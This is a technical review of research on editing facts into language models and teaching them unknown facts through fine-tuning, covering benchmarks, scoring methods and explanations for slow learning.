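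The study also can't show that unfamiliar entities are harder than familiar ones, because it excludes existing entities. GPT-2 XL reached only 64.1% even when given the definition, so many of the errors probably come from a weak model or difficult questions.

### Targets that the model considered unlikely

Another approach is to measure how unlikely the new answer is before the edit. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, call this the "perplexingness" of a fact:

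perplexingness = −log P_before(o\* | s, r).

Here P_before(o\* | s, r) is the probability the unedited model gives the new object o\* after a prompt with the subject and relation. They define the ineffectiveness of the edit the same way, but with the probability after the edit. If unlikely targets are harder to write into the model, the two numbers should rise together.

Ge and colleagues tested this with four editing methods on 2,000 CounterFact edits in each of three models. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

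| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All twelve correlations are statistically significant, but with 2,000 edits any correlation above about 0.04 would be. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation the two measures have in common, is 41% for MEMIT in GPT-2 Large but less than 1% for both ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J, the largest of the three models. A second dataset, with 198 edits such as "a cat is a kind of plant", showed a similar pattern. Correlations for fine-tuning and LoRA ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, while those for ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J were too close to zero to be significant.

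A low starting probability predicts a weak edit in some models, but barely does for ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J. Some of the correlation may also come from the answers themselves, because a long or unusual name tends to have a low probability in any sentence, both before and after an edit, regardless of what the model has learned about the subject.

A bigger problem in applying the result to missing facts is that the targets in both datasets are false. Meng and colleagues also chose CounterFact's targets to start with low scores compared with the true answers. A low probability for a target in these datasets therefore often means that the model assigns a higher probability to a different answer.

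A model can give an answer a low probability because it strongly favors another answer, or because the fact is missing and it favors no answer strongly. A model asked what kind of thing a cat is puts most of its probability on "animal" and almost none on "plant". If it is asked who founded an obscure company, it may spread its probability over thousands of names, so the right one also gets almost none. Perplexingness can be equal in the two cases, although an edit has to replace a strongly favored answer only in the first. Ge and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the probability of the original answer and the outcome of the edit.

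### Rare biomedical facts

Yi and colleagues tested the effect of rarity directly by counting the PubMed documents that mention both a fact's subject and its object. The facts came from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and the team used software that links different names for the same disease or treatment. They then edited six models, including BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed.

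Before editing, BioMedLM's accuracy was 22.9% lower on rare facts (fewer than 10 shared documents) than on common ones (at least 1,000). Editing with ROME improved accuracy on rare facts, but it was still 16.2% lower than on common ones. These are relative differences, so if accuracy on common facts were 80%, a 16.2% gap would put accuracy on rare facts at about 67%.

The gap hardly appears when the test repeats the wording of the edit. ROME then succeeded on 98.0% of rare facts and 98.7% of common ones. On paraphrases, the figures were 68.4% and 72.5%. The other methods show similar gaps on paraphrases:

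| Method | Rare facts | Common facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 68.4% | 72.5% |
| MEMIT | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| MEND | 46.8% | 49.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.4% | 44.6% |
| IKE | 43.7% | 48.8% |

MEND trains a separate network to turn fine-tuning gradients into weight changes. IKE places the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples and doesn't change the weights, yet it has the largest gap of the five, about 5 points. This suggests that rare facts are harder to use for reasons mostly unrelated to how an edit changes the weights.

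The group of common facts has only 210 triples. If each triple had one paraphrase, the margin of error on ROME's 72.5% is about 6 points, which is larger than the gap. But ROME also scored 72.5% on the 1,103 triples with 100 to 999 shared documents, so the gap is probably real.

Yi and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to relations with several correct answers. Hypertension, for example, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. Among the rare facts, 90.4% involve such relations, and the share falls as facts become more common. For questions with a single answer, accuracy before editing barely varied with the number of shared documents. BioGPT, another biomedical model, was more than twice as accurate on single-answer facts as on those with several answers.

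Part of this comes from the scoring, which accepts only the object in the tested triple. If that object is heart disease and the model answers "stroke", the answer counts as wrong although it is true. An edit helps by steering the model toward the true answer that the test accepts. This may be why, among rare facts, ROME reduced the advantage of those with a single answer from 42.2% to 16.4%. The remaining advantage could still reflect a real difficulty, since the new answer may compete with others that the model also associates with the subject.

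### When popular facts are harder

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern. They measured the popularity of CounterFact facts by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths between subject and object in Wikidata. They then edited the facts with ROME and MEMIT.

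Edit success on the original prompts stayed high and declined only gently as popularity rose, but it dropped much more on paraphrases. For the most popular facts, ROME's success was below its average by about 14 points when popularity was measured by page views, 21 by links and 9 by paths. The corresponding drops for MEMIT were about 11, 13 and 7 points.

In both studies the difference shows up mainly on paraphrases, but in opposite directions. A likely explanation is that they tested different kinds of edit. Yi and colleagues wrote true facts into the models, and what a model has already learned about a common disease can support a true fact about it. Ma and colleagues replaced true facts with false ones, so the more a model had learned about the subject, the more stored information it had that supported the old answer. Their edited models did often go back to the old answer when the prompt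 included related text about the subject.

An experiment by Gottesman and colleagues fits this explanation. They took questions that a model with 1 billion parameters had answered correctly at some stage of its training, and put a false answer in the prompt, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". They had labelled the entities in the training text, so they could count how often the subject had appeared with each answer. The model was most likely to give the false answer when the subject had rarely appeared with the true one. It was also more likely to do so when the subject had rarely appeared with the false answer, so the rarity of that pairing did not make the edit harder. These edits were in the prompt, so the result may not hold for edits to the weights.

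Ge and colleagues found that the old answer's probability made no difference. This need not conflict with the finding above, because they measured the edit only on the original prompt, where Ma and colleagues also found that popularity mattered little.

Ma and colleagues also checked how many of the old answers the models already knew. Llama 2 7B chat gave the original CounterFact answer 31.8% of the time from the bare prompt, and 57.0% with instructions and examples. So many of their less popular facts were probably missing from the model, or at least hard to recall. If so, their comparison is partly between replacing a known fact and inserting a missing one, and inserting was easier.

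### Questions that the model first answered wrongly

Some benchmarks remove facts that the model already knows. Without this step, scores after an edit are hard to interpret. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B scored 47.4% on WikiData-recent and 37.5% on ZsRE before any edit.

Their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, starts from 143,557 Wikidata triples in 26 topics. They dropped triples whose question has more than one answer, which avoids the problem that complicates the biomedical study. They then tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and sampled about 2,000 of the facts each model got wrong, so every model has 0% accuracy before editing.

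FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, scored almost 100% on the older datasets but only about 60% on these facts in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT's scores fell similarly. ROME generally did better than MEMIT, and placing the fact in the prompt did better than either.

This is only limited evidence that unknown facts are harder to write, because a wrong answer doesn't mean that a fact is missing. HalluEditBench mixes missing facts with outdated, mistaken and poorly recalled ones. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist because its information is out of date, so the edit has to replace an old answer. The unedited models also got some of the same facts right when the question was worded differently or offered several options.

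### How lenient scoring hides failures

Scoring can matter even more than the choice of facts. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit from three ordinary question-answering datasets. Like Huang and colleagues, they tested edits only on questions the model had answered wrongly, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model. They scored the same edits in two ways.

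The older way is more lenient. It tests the model on the same question used for the edit. It also uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer even if the model would have got them wrong. The scorer ignores any output beyond the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partial matches. In the stricter version, the model receives instructions along with the question, writes its own answer and stops by itself, and a second language model judges the result.

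Average success on QAEdit fell from about 96% to 39% under a stricter test. That average understates how well ROME did because it includes two methods that almost completely failed the stricter test. In Llama 3 8B, ROME's success fell from 98.7% to 69.1% on QAEdit, from 99.6% to 82.0% on ZsRE and from 99.9% to 87.7% on CounterFact.

Under the stricter scoring, ROME did 13 to 19 points worse on questions the model had got wrong than on the two standard benchmarks. ROME's score was also lowest on QAEdit in the other two models. These results are consistent with unknown facts being harder, but the datasets also differ in topic and in the form of their questions and answers.

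Yang and colleagues changed one element of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions. With instructions in the prompt, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered the score more, from 78.3% to 55.6%. Some models gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Another answer began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In many of these failures the model didn't stop after the correct answer, a problem that would presumably affect familiar facts too.

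Teacher forcing could hide a difficulty that is more specific to unfamiliar facts. The answer to one QAEdit question is Horacio Coppola, the husband of the photographer Grete Stern. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the first name even if it would have begun with a different one, and only has to supply the rest. Unfamiliar names often have several tokens, so this help matters more for them than for a one-token answer like "Paris".

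A third kind of scoring compares the new answer with an old one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes the usual version, which counts an edit as successful if the new answer has become more likely than the old one, even if the model outputs something else. This test makes little sense for a missing fact, because the old answer may never have been likely.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests include Qwen3-14B, reports the same general gap between standard tests and realistic use. In practice-oriented settings, all methods that modify weights fell well short of their near-perfect scores on single edits, while retrieval held up much better.

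### Datasets that label edits as new or replacement

Several recent datasets separate new facts from replaced ones, but many tests keep only the replacements. The part of *MQuAKE* (2023) that covers real changes, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson, leaves out facts that GPT-J could not recall. *SUIT* (2025) keeps a CounterFact edit only if the unedited model gives the true answer, so that its scores measure editing rather than insertion. It could not apply this filter to ZsRE because the model rarely produced the answer in the form the dataset expects.

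Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed labels in *WikiFactDiff*. They compared Wikidata snapshots from January 4, 2021 and February 27, 2023 and sorted 327,688 updates by what had changed. They chose the first date so that the new facts would be absent from The Pile, GPT-J's training corpus.

| Kind of update | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer replaces an old one | Biden replaces Trump as US head of government | 32,875 | 10% |
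| New answer joins existing ones | An organisation gains a member | 1,533 | 0.5% |
| Existing subject gains a new relation | A person's date of death | 155,105 | 47% |
| New subject | ChatGPT | 132,857 | 41% |
| Old answer lapses, or other change | A player leaves a team | 5,318 | 2% |

By this count, only a tenth of real updates replace an old answer, the case that most benchmarks are designed for. Adding an answer to a list needs its own test because the old answers should be kept. *COMPKE* (2025) therefore separately scores whether the new answer appears and whether the old ones remain.

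Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested edits only on replacements because they considered existing methods unsuited to the other kinds. In GPT-J, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one for 99.7% of 10,412 replacements. This test is easy to pass, since unedited GPT-J already passed it in 44.6% of cases.

The same experiment also reports a stricter measure, the probability of the new answer minus that of the old one. This difference averaged −1.4 percentage points before the edits. After them, it averaged 95.5 points on the original wording and 59.5 points on other wordings. The small starting difference suggests that GPT-J often had no firm preference for the old answer, even though the dataset labels every edit as a replacement. Many of these edits were probably closer to insertions, and ROME still made them almost perfectly in the original wording.

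The labels for new facts have a similar weakness. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that a relation newly added to Wikidata may describe an old fact, as when someone adds the population of a village that has existed for centuries. A model's pretraining data may already include that figure from another source. The entries for new subjects are safer because each subject must have a creation, birth, discovery or announcement date after January 4, 2021.

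## Does fine-tuning teach unknown facts, and how quickly?

Fine-tuning can teach a model most of the unknown facts in its training examples, at least well enough to answer the same questions correctly. This often takes many passes through the examples. In a short run, the model mostly gets better at using facts it already had. Both findings come from an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, which later studies have repeated and modified.

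### Training on a mix of known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, on short questions and answers from EntityQuestions, such as "Where is Paris located?" (France). They first sorted the facts into four grades, from HighlyKnown to Unknown, and then built training sets of 6,142 examples each. The share of Unknown facts varied between sets, up to 100%, while the mix of relations, such as birthplace and spouse, stayed the same.

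The researchers trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and let all of its weights change. They tracked how many training examples the model answered correctly, which they call fitting those examples. They also measured accuracy on test questions whose subjects and objects did not appear in the training set. Training couldn't directly teach those answers, so a fall in test accuracy meant that the model was getting wrong some facts it could recall before, errors the researchers call hallucinations.

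When half of the examples were Unknown, test accuracy peaked early, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Test accuracy then fell as the model fitted more Unknown examples. By epoch 50, every model had fitted its whole training set, including the Unknown examples.

Part of this difference in speed is expected, because the base model can already answer HighlyKnown questions. Fine-tuning only has to teach it the format for those, whereas for Unknown questions it also has to add the fact. The experiment shows that new facts take longer to fit than facts the model already knows, but not that they take longer to fit in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because it didn't measure how many repetitions the same facts would need in pretraining.

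### More wrong answers once the facts are learned

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect on test accuracy, in percent, with a simple formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the number of Known examples the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for Unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and epochs.

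For the set that is half known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has fitted all the known examples and none of the Unknown ones (K = 0.5, U = 0). Fitting all the Unknown examples as well raises U to 0.5 and lowers the prediction to 36.4%. The measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its early peak to 38.8% at epoch 50. The predictions are about 2.4 points too low at both stages, but the predicted fall of 4.2 points matches the measured fall.

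Models fit Unknown examples late, so the formula can't separate the effect of learning them from the effect of long training. To separate the two, the researchers removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. Long training then did little harm. When they stopped training at the early peak, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference. So the errors came from learning the unknown facts, which did little harm in the training set until the model learned them.

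The damage was greatest when the training set contained only Unknown facts. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% at epoch 50. Early stopping protects older knowledge, but largely because training ends before the model has learned the new facts. That suits a developer who only wants the model to answer questions in a certain format, but not one who wants to add facts.

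### Does fine-tuning mainly bring out existing knowledge?

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. Their evidence includes a comparison involving MaybeKnown facts, which the base model gets right with some prompts and wrong with others. Models trained only on MaybeKnown facts answered 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for models trained only on HighlyKnown facts. The test facts were absent from both training sets, so training on MaybeKnown facts must have helped the models recall facts they already had.

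This conclusion fits a run of 5 to 10 epochs well. After 50 epochs, though, fine-tuning had also taught the model thousands of answers it had never given before. The researchers write that models "struggle" to learn new facts, and explain in a footnote that they mean the models converge slowly.

*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that fine-tuning brings out existing knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B only on MaybeKnown facts and then graded the other facts again. Of the 97,841 facts that had been WeaklyKnown or Unknown, 11% moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown. About half of this may be noise, since grading the model twice before fine-tuning moved 5% of such facts up to MaybeKnown. But the second grading moved none of them to HighlyKnown, while 3,618 reached that level after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may infer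 some facts from related ones. Better recall of facts it had already stored would also explain the result.

### What later studies confirmed

The original experiment used a single model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated it with two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and with Llama 3.1 8B, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) learned 94.6% of the Unknown facts, while its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Without the Unknown facts in training, that accuracy stayed at about 96%. The larger models showed the same pattern.

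Kaplan and colleagues also found that the loss is largely avoidable. They penalized the model when its answer probabilities moved too far from those of an earlier version. The model still learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts, and its accuracy on the other HighlyKnown facts ended only about 2 points below the peak.

In one set of tests, they made up place names such as "Bergadena", assigned each one to a real country and trained the model on between 1,000 and 1 million of these pairs. The model learned all of them at every scale, which is strong evidence that a model can learn a fact even if it has never seen the subject. But the tests covered only one relation, and the answers were familiar country names, so the model didn't have to learn to produce any new ones.

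### Where the first result needs qualifying

The overall share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data poorly predicts how much accuracy on known facts falls. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first taught a model some of these facts through further pretraining, so they knew which facts were new in the later fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute, such as university, was new, the model's accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the fine-tuning data also included some known facts about that attribute.

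They saw this after only three epochs, their standard setting, and they describe 20 epochs as enough to learn most of the unknown facts. A short run can therefore still harm older knowledge, although the early-stopping result might suggest otherwise.

The relationship may also be less regular in ordinary training data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the replies in a set of assistant conversations into separate claims and tested which of them Qwen3 4B could already recall. They then trained three models on replies in which 100%, 50% or 0% of the factual claims were known. When these models wrote biographies, evidence supported 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of their claims respectively. Training on half unknown claims made the biographies less accurate, but training on only unknown claims made almost no further difference.

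Some of the first model's advantage came from refusing to answer. It refused 214 of 500 requests for a biography, while the other two models refused 13 and 4. Becker and colleagues call fine-tuning a poor way to add facts, but they measured the accuracy of new text and did not test whether the models had learned the unknown claims.

The speed of learning also depends on the training settings. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 500 unknown facts with close to 100% success in 10 epochs. They used LoRA with very small added matrices and a learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Theirs was 100 times the main rate in the PaLM experiment, although rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't directly comparable.

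With 3,000 unknown facts, the model still learned 98% in 10 epochs. When Pletenev and colleagues added ten known facts for every unknown one, it learned only 48% in the same number of epochs. They interpret this as slower learning rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

### Teaching a model 800 medical codes

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi followed individual facts through training to see which ones the model learned first. Their facts came from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms in which every term has a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The codes are arbitrary, so they can't be inferred from the meaning of the terms.

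One study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 800 pairs of terms and codes, using LoRA and five wordings of each question. Before training, the model gave the correct code for 22 terms, or 2.8%. After 20 epochs, the study counted 71.9% as learned. It counts a fact as learned from the first epoch in which the model answers correctly, so the total may include facts the model later got wrong.

Facts with latent knowledge, meaning at least one correct answer in 50 samples before training, were much easier to teach:

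| | With latent knowledge | Without detected latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Mean time to learn | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Fastest learning | 21.1% of facts per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% of facts per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| State at the end | No further gains after about epoch 10 | Still learning at epoch 20 |

The model also learned facts faster when it had more latent knowledge of them. Facts that were correct in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 epoch on average, and those with fewer correct samples took 3.4. The true average for facts without detected latent knowledge is probably higher than 11.4 epochs, because about 30% of them were still unlearned when training stopped.

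Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi express the effect as a hazard ratio, a measure from medical statistics that compares how quickly an event, here the first correct answer, happens in two groups. The ratio is 2.6 in their abstract and 2.72 in their table, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.98 to 3.73. A ratio of 2.6 means that, among facts the model has not yet learned, it learns those with latent knowledge at about 2.6 times the rate of the others. If it learns 5% of the remaining facts without latent knowledge in an epoch, it would learn roughly 13% of the remaining facts with latent knowledge. The ratio changed during training, so the published number is an average.

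The estimate accounts for how often the term and its code appear in the medical literature, and how many disease annotations use the term. Annotations are entries in which curators link a disease to its symptoms. The number of annotations was also a strong predictor, with a hazard ratio of 2.42 for an increase of one standard deviation. Latent knowledge has the highest ratio in the table, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable, because the one for latent knowledge compares terms that have it with terms that don't, while the one for annotations measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. The safer conclusion is that both predict faster learning.

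### Most of the learned facts had no detected latent knowledge

Despite the difference between the two groups, roughly nine out of ten facts the model learned had shown no sign of latent knowledge before fine-tuning. The percentages imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 facts. It learned nearly all of those, and also more than 500 of the others.

Some of these facts may still have been weakly stored, because 50 samples can miss latent knowledge. This is unlikely to explain all of them, but the experiment can't show how many were entirely new to the model.

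The result is also limited because Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi left out the many terms that never appear in curated annotations. They expect fine-tuning to be inefficient for such terms, but they didn't test this. The study therefore provides little evidence about facts wholly absent from text. The invented places of Kaplan and colleagues are better evidence, although a familiar country name is easier to produce than a seven-digit code.

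A second experiment used the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions and parts of the cell, to test whether learning some codes helps with others. The model trained on 400 pairs of terms and codes and was tested on another 379 that it had originally got wrong. It gave the correct code for 22 of these, or 5.8%, at some point in the 20 epochs. Nearly all of this improvement came from the 40 or so terms for which the model had latent knowledge. Since the codes are arbitrary, training most likely made it easier for the model to recall pairs it had already stored. This agrees with the PaLM experiment, in which fine-tuning also helped the model recall known facts that were not in the training set.

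### What each study counts as learning

The percentages in these studies aren't directly comparable because the studies differed in how many times the models saw the facts and how the researchers scored the answers.

| Study | Unknown facts in training | Times the model saw each fact | What counted as learned | Share learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Up to 6,142 | 50 | Correct answer to the training question | 100% |
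| Kaplan and colleagues, smallest model | 8,000 | Until learning levelled off | Correct answer to the training question | 94.6% |
| Pletenev and colleagues | 3,000 | 10 | Correct answer anywhere in the reply | 98% |
| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | 778 of the 800 pairs | 100 | First correct code in any epoch | 71.9% of all pairs |

Papers also differ in what they count as an epoch. In the study of medical codes, one epoch includes five wordings of each fact, so a fact that takes 11.4 epochs to learn has appeared about 57 times.

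All four studies test whether a model can recall facts from its training set, which is a fairly low standard. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates recalling a fact from recognising it and finds that the two emerge at different points in training. Using a fact is harder still. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one repeated statement for 24 to 192 steps, and longer training did not improve its answers to questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others.

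### Why slow learning doesn't mean a fact is unlearnable

A fact is slow to learn if the model needs many examples or updates before it gives the right answer. To show that a method can't teach the fact at all, a researcher would need to find that learning levels off despite more training. The PaLM model eventually fitted every unknown fact. In the study of medical codes, the model was still learning new facts when training stopped after 20 epochs at one learning rate. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi note that longer training might teach nearly all of the remaining 28%.

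An earlier study, *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025), shows that results from a small training budget can be misleading. It used the same model and almost the same settings, but only 200 pairs per catalogue. Accuracy on the symptom codes rose from 0.4% to 0.6%. This figure combines trained and held-out terms, so it understates how many of the trained pairs the model learned. The model saw each pair 100 times in both studies, but the smaller set produced only about 630 weight updates, compared with 2,500 in the later study.

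The number of updates probably doesn't fully explain the weak result for symptom codes, because the same amount of training improved accuracy on the trained Gene Ontology pairs by up to 77%. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the weak result to how rarely symptom codes appear in text.

One training method can also fail on facts that another teaches easily. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention parts of their smallest model, it learned 1% of the unknown facts, but it learned about 95% when they trained all the weights. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) taught symptom codes to Llama 2 7B, an older model, which averaged over 99% accuracy on the terms in its training set. They took those terms from the catalogue, so the set probably included many of the unannotated terms that the study of 800 codes left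 out.

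## Why are unknown facts slow to learn, and are any unlearnable?

Unknown facts are slow to learn partly because a trained model already predicts other answers, often with confidence, and training has to weaken those predictions first. An arbitrary fact also takes many repetitions. There is some evidence that models become worse at learning late in pretraining, and that missing background knowledge holds them back, but both findings have other possible explanations. Lack of room in the weights is very unlikely to be the cause, at least for the few hundred or few thousand facts in a typical experiment. Nobody appears to have found a fact that models cannot learn.

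### Confident answers about people the model has never seen

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied fact learning in a controlled setting by training a model with 44 million parameters on short biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers had 25 sentence templates for each attribute and held back five per person for testing. A correct answer in a held-back template therefore shows that the model has learned the fact, not just memorised a sentence.

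The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned which values each attribute can take, such as the list of universities. Its predictions then plateaued at about the level of an ideal model that has these lists but no information about any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model learned facts about individuals only after the plateau.

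During the plateau, the attention layers were forming the links that carry information from a person's name to the answer. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns taken from one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. A pretrained model already has these links, so the plateau can't explain why fine-tuning is slow.

Zucchet and colleagues point instead to the model's overconfidence about people it has never seen. As soon as it learned facts about the people in its training text, it also began to give confident wrong answers for 16,000 others. Suppose there are 200 universities. A model with no information about a person should give each one a probability of 0.5%. If it strongly favours a wrong university, the right one may be left with 0.01%, and training has to raise that 50-fold just to match an uninformed guess.

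Fine-tuning on new people went as this would predict. In the first few hundred steps, the model learned very little about them, and its recall of the original people dropped sharply. With longer training, it did learn about the new people. Replay, which mixes old biographies into the new data, did not prevent the early drop but helped the model recover older facts later.

The slow start seems to come from the feed-forward layers, because the attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. A toy network with one hidden layer and no attention behaved similarly.

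Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining (about 11 times each, judging by their settings). Accuracy on these people rose from 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid drop. So the problem comes from the people being unfamiliar, not from fine-tuning itself. This agrees with the finding that a model learned medical codes faster when it had latent knowledge of them. But the model's misplaced confidence is not the only difference between unfamiliar and rare people, and no experiment in the study removed that confidence while keeping everything else the same.

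### How much wrong predictions delay learning

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the starting disadvantage in bits. The researchers used LoRA to train frozen models to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Because the tokens are random, nothing a model learned in pretraining can help it predict them. Each token therefore contains 11 bits (2^11 = 2,048), and each sequence contains 704 bits.

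The number of bits a model needs to encode a sequence is −log₂ of the probability it gives that sequence. An uninformed guess requires 704 bits. Before training on the sequences, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits, 364 more than an uninformed guess, because its predictions favoured ordinary text. Tan and colleagues count a sequence as partly stored only once the model needs fewer than 704 bits to encode it. The table compares five models, each with about one bit to memorise per trainable parameter.

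| Frozen model | Excess bits at the start | Stored after 2,000 steps | Stored after 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,254 | 0% | 73% |
| Pythia-160M | 1,214 | 44% | 87% |
| Pythia-410M | 331 | 81% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 364 | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 353 | 98% | 98% |

The two models with the largest excess were the slowest to start, as the overconfidence explanation predicts. But they are also the smallest models, and Pythia-160M learned much faster than Pythia-70M from nearly the same starting point. Overconfidence probably delays learning, but it can't explain all of the difference.

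Having to undo a pretrained model's confident predictions seems to slow learning more than it limits how much the model can store. Tan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on an untrained model, which has no such predictions, and also trained one number that scales its outputs. Four of five LoRA configurations stored only 2% to 7% more on the untrained model than on the pretrained version, and the fifth stored 31% more.

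### Do models become worse at learning during pretraining?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, suggest that a long pretraining itself makes new facts harder to add. They describe the output of a feed-forward layer as a weighted sum,

FFN(x) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m.

The v's are fixed vectors in the layer's second matrix, and Kim and colleagues treat these vectors as stored memories. The coefficients c₁ to c_m depend on the input x and set how much each vector contributes to the sum. Together, the coefficients form the vector that ROME uses as a key.

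Knowledge entropy measures how evenly the model uses these vectors. Kim and colleagues ran the model on 2,000 texts from its pretraining corpus, averaged the size of each coefficient over all tokens, and divided by the total to get shares p₁ to p_m. The entropy of a layer is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. A layer with four equally used vectors has an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39. If one vector has a share of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.17.

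The measure matters for learning because training changes the vectors with large coefficients most. The gradient for vᵢ is the gradient for the layer's output multiplied by cᵢ. If a model relies heavily on a few vectors, training on new facts keeps changing those same vectors, and the facts may overwrite one another.

In OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, knowledge entropy fell steadily but only slightly during pretraining. In the smaller model, it stayed between about 143 and 144 over the period that Kim and colleagues plotted, a change of less than 1%.

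To test whether learning also suffered, they further trained each of several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during pretraining) on biomedical abstracts. They mixed in 130 paragraphs about fictional entities, 70 of them in ten different wordings and the other 60 only once. They then measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers improved, as a percentage of its starting value. The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter model at three learning rates.

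| Learning rate | 16% of pretraining done | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 (main setting) | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| 0.001 | 17.3% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.0001 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |

In the main setting, the last checkpoint learned clearly less than the earlier ones. For paragraphs that appeared only once, the correct answers became less likely after training. But at the lowest learning rate, the last checkpoint did slightly better than the first, and better than it had at the main rate. A final checkpoint has finished pretraining at a very low learning rate, so suddenly returning to a high one may disturb it more than it would an unfinished model. Part of the apparent decline could therefore come from the choice of learning rate rather than a lasting loss of the ability to learn.

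Knowledge entropy and learning had a correlation of 0.94 across checkpoints. Both change as pretraining goes on, so this alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Kim and colleagues therefore altered the final checkpoint. In each layer, they took the half of the vectors with the smallest coefficients and raised those coefficients to the layer's average or above by scaling up the weights that produce them. The altered model generally learned more of the new facts and lost less of its older knowledge. A weaker setting, which raised the coefficients to only half the average, made both learning and retention worse.

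This is evidence that uneven use of the vectors does some harm. But the altered model still learned less than a mid-pretraining checkpoint with similar knowledge entropy, and the same change made early and middle checkpoints perform worse. Late models must also differ from earlier ones in some way other than knowledge entropy.

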